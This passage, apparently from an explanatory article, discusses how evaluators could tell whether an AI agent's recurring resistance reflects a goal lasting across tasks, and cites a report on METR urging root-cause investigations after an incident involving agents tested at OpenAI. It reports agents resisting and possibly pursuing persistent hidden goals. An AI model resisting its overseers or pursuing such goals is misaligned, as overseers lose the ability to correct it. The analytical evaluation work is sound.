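| During unrelated jobs, with resistance always serving the same end | It may have a goal that lasts across tasks |

Resistance could still be a habit the agent learned by imitation. The evidence that the agent has a goal would be stronger if it changed its method when the first one failed, and gave up success at its assigned job to reach the same end. Evaluators would also need to test whether the agent looks ahead, and ideally have a way to alter its internal representation of the suspected goal.

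The agent's training history matters too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI. Their agreement excluded both questions, and also whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Their findings therefore can't show whether any of the agents had a goal that would have lasted beyond the test.
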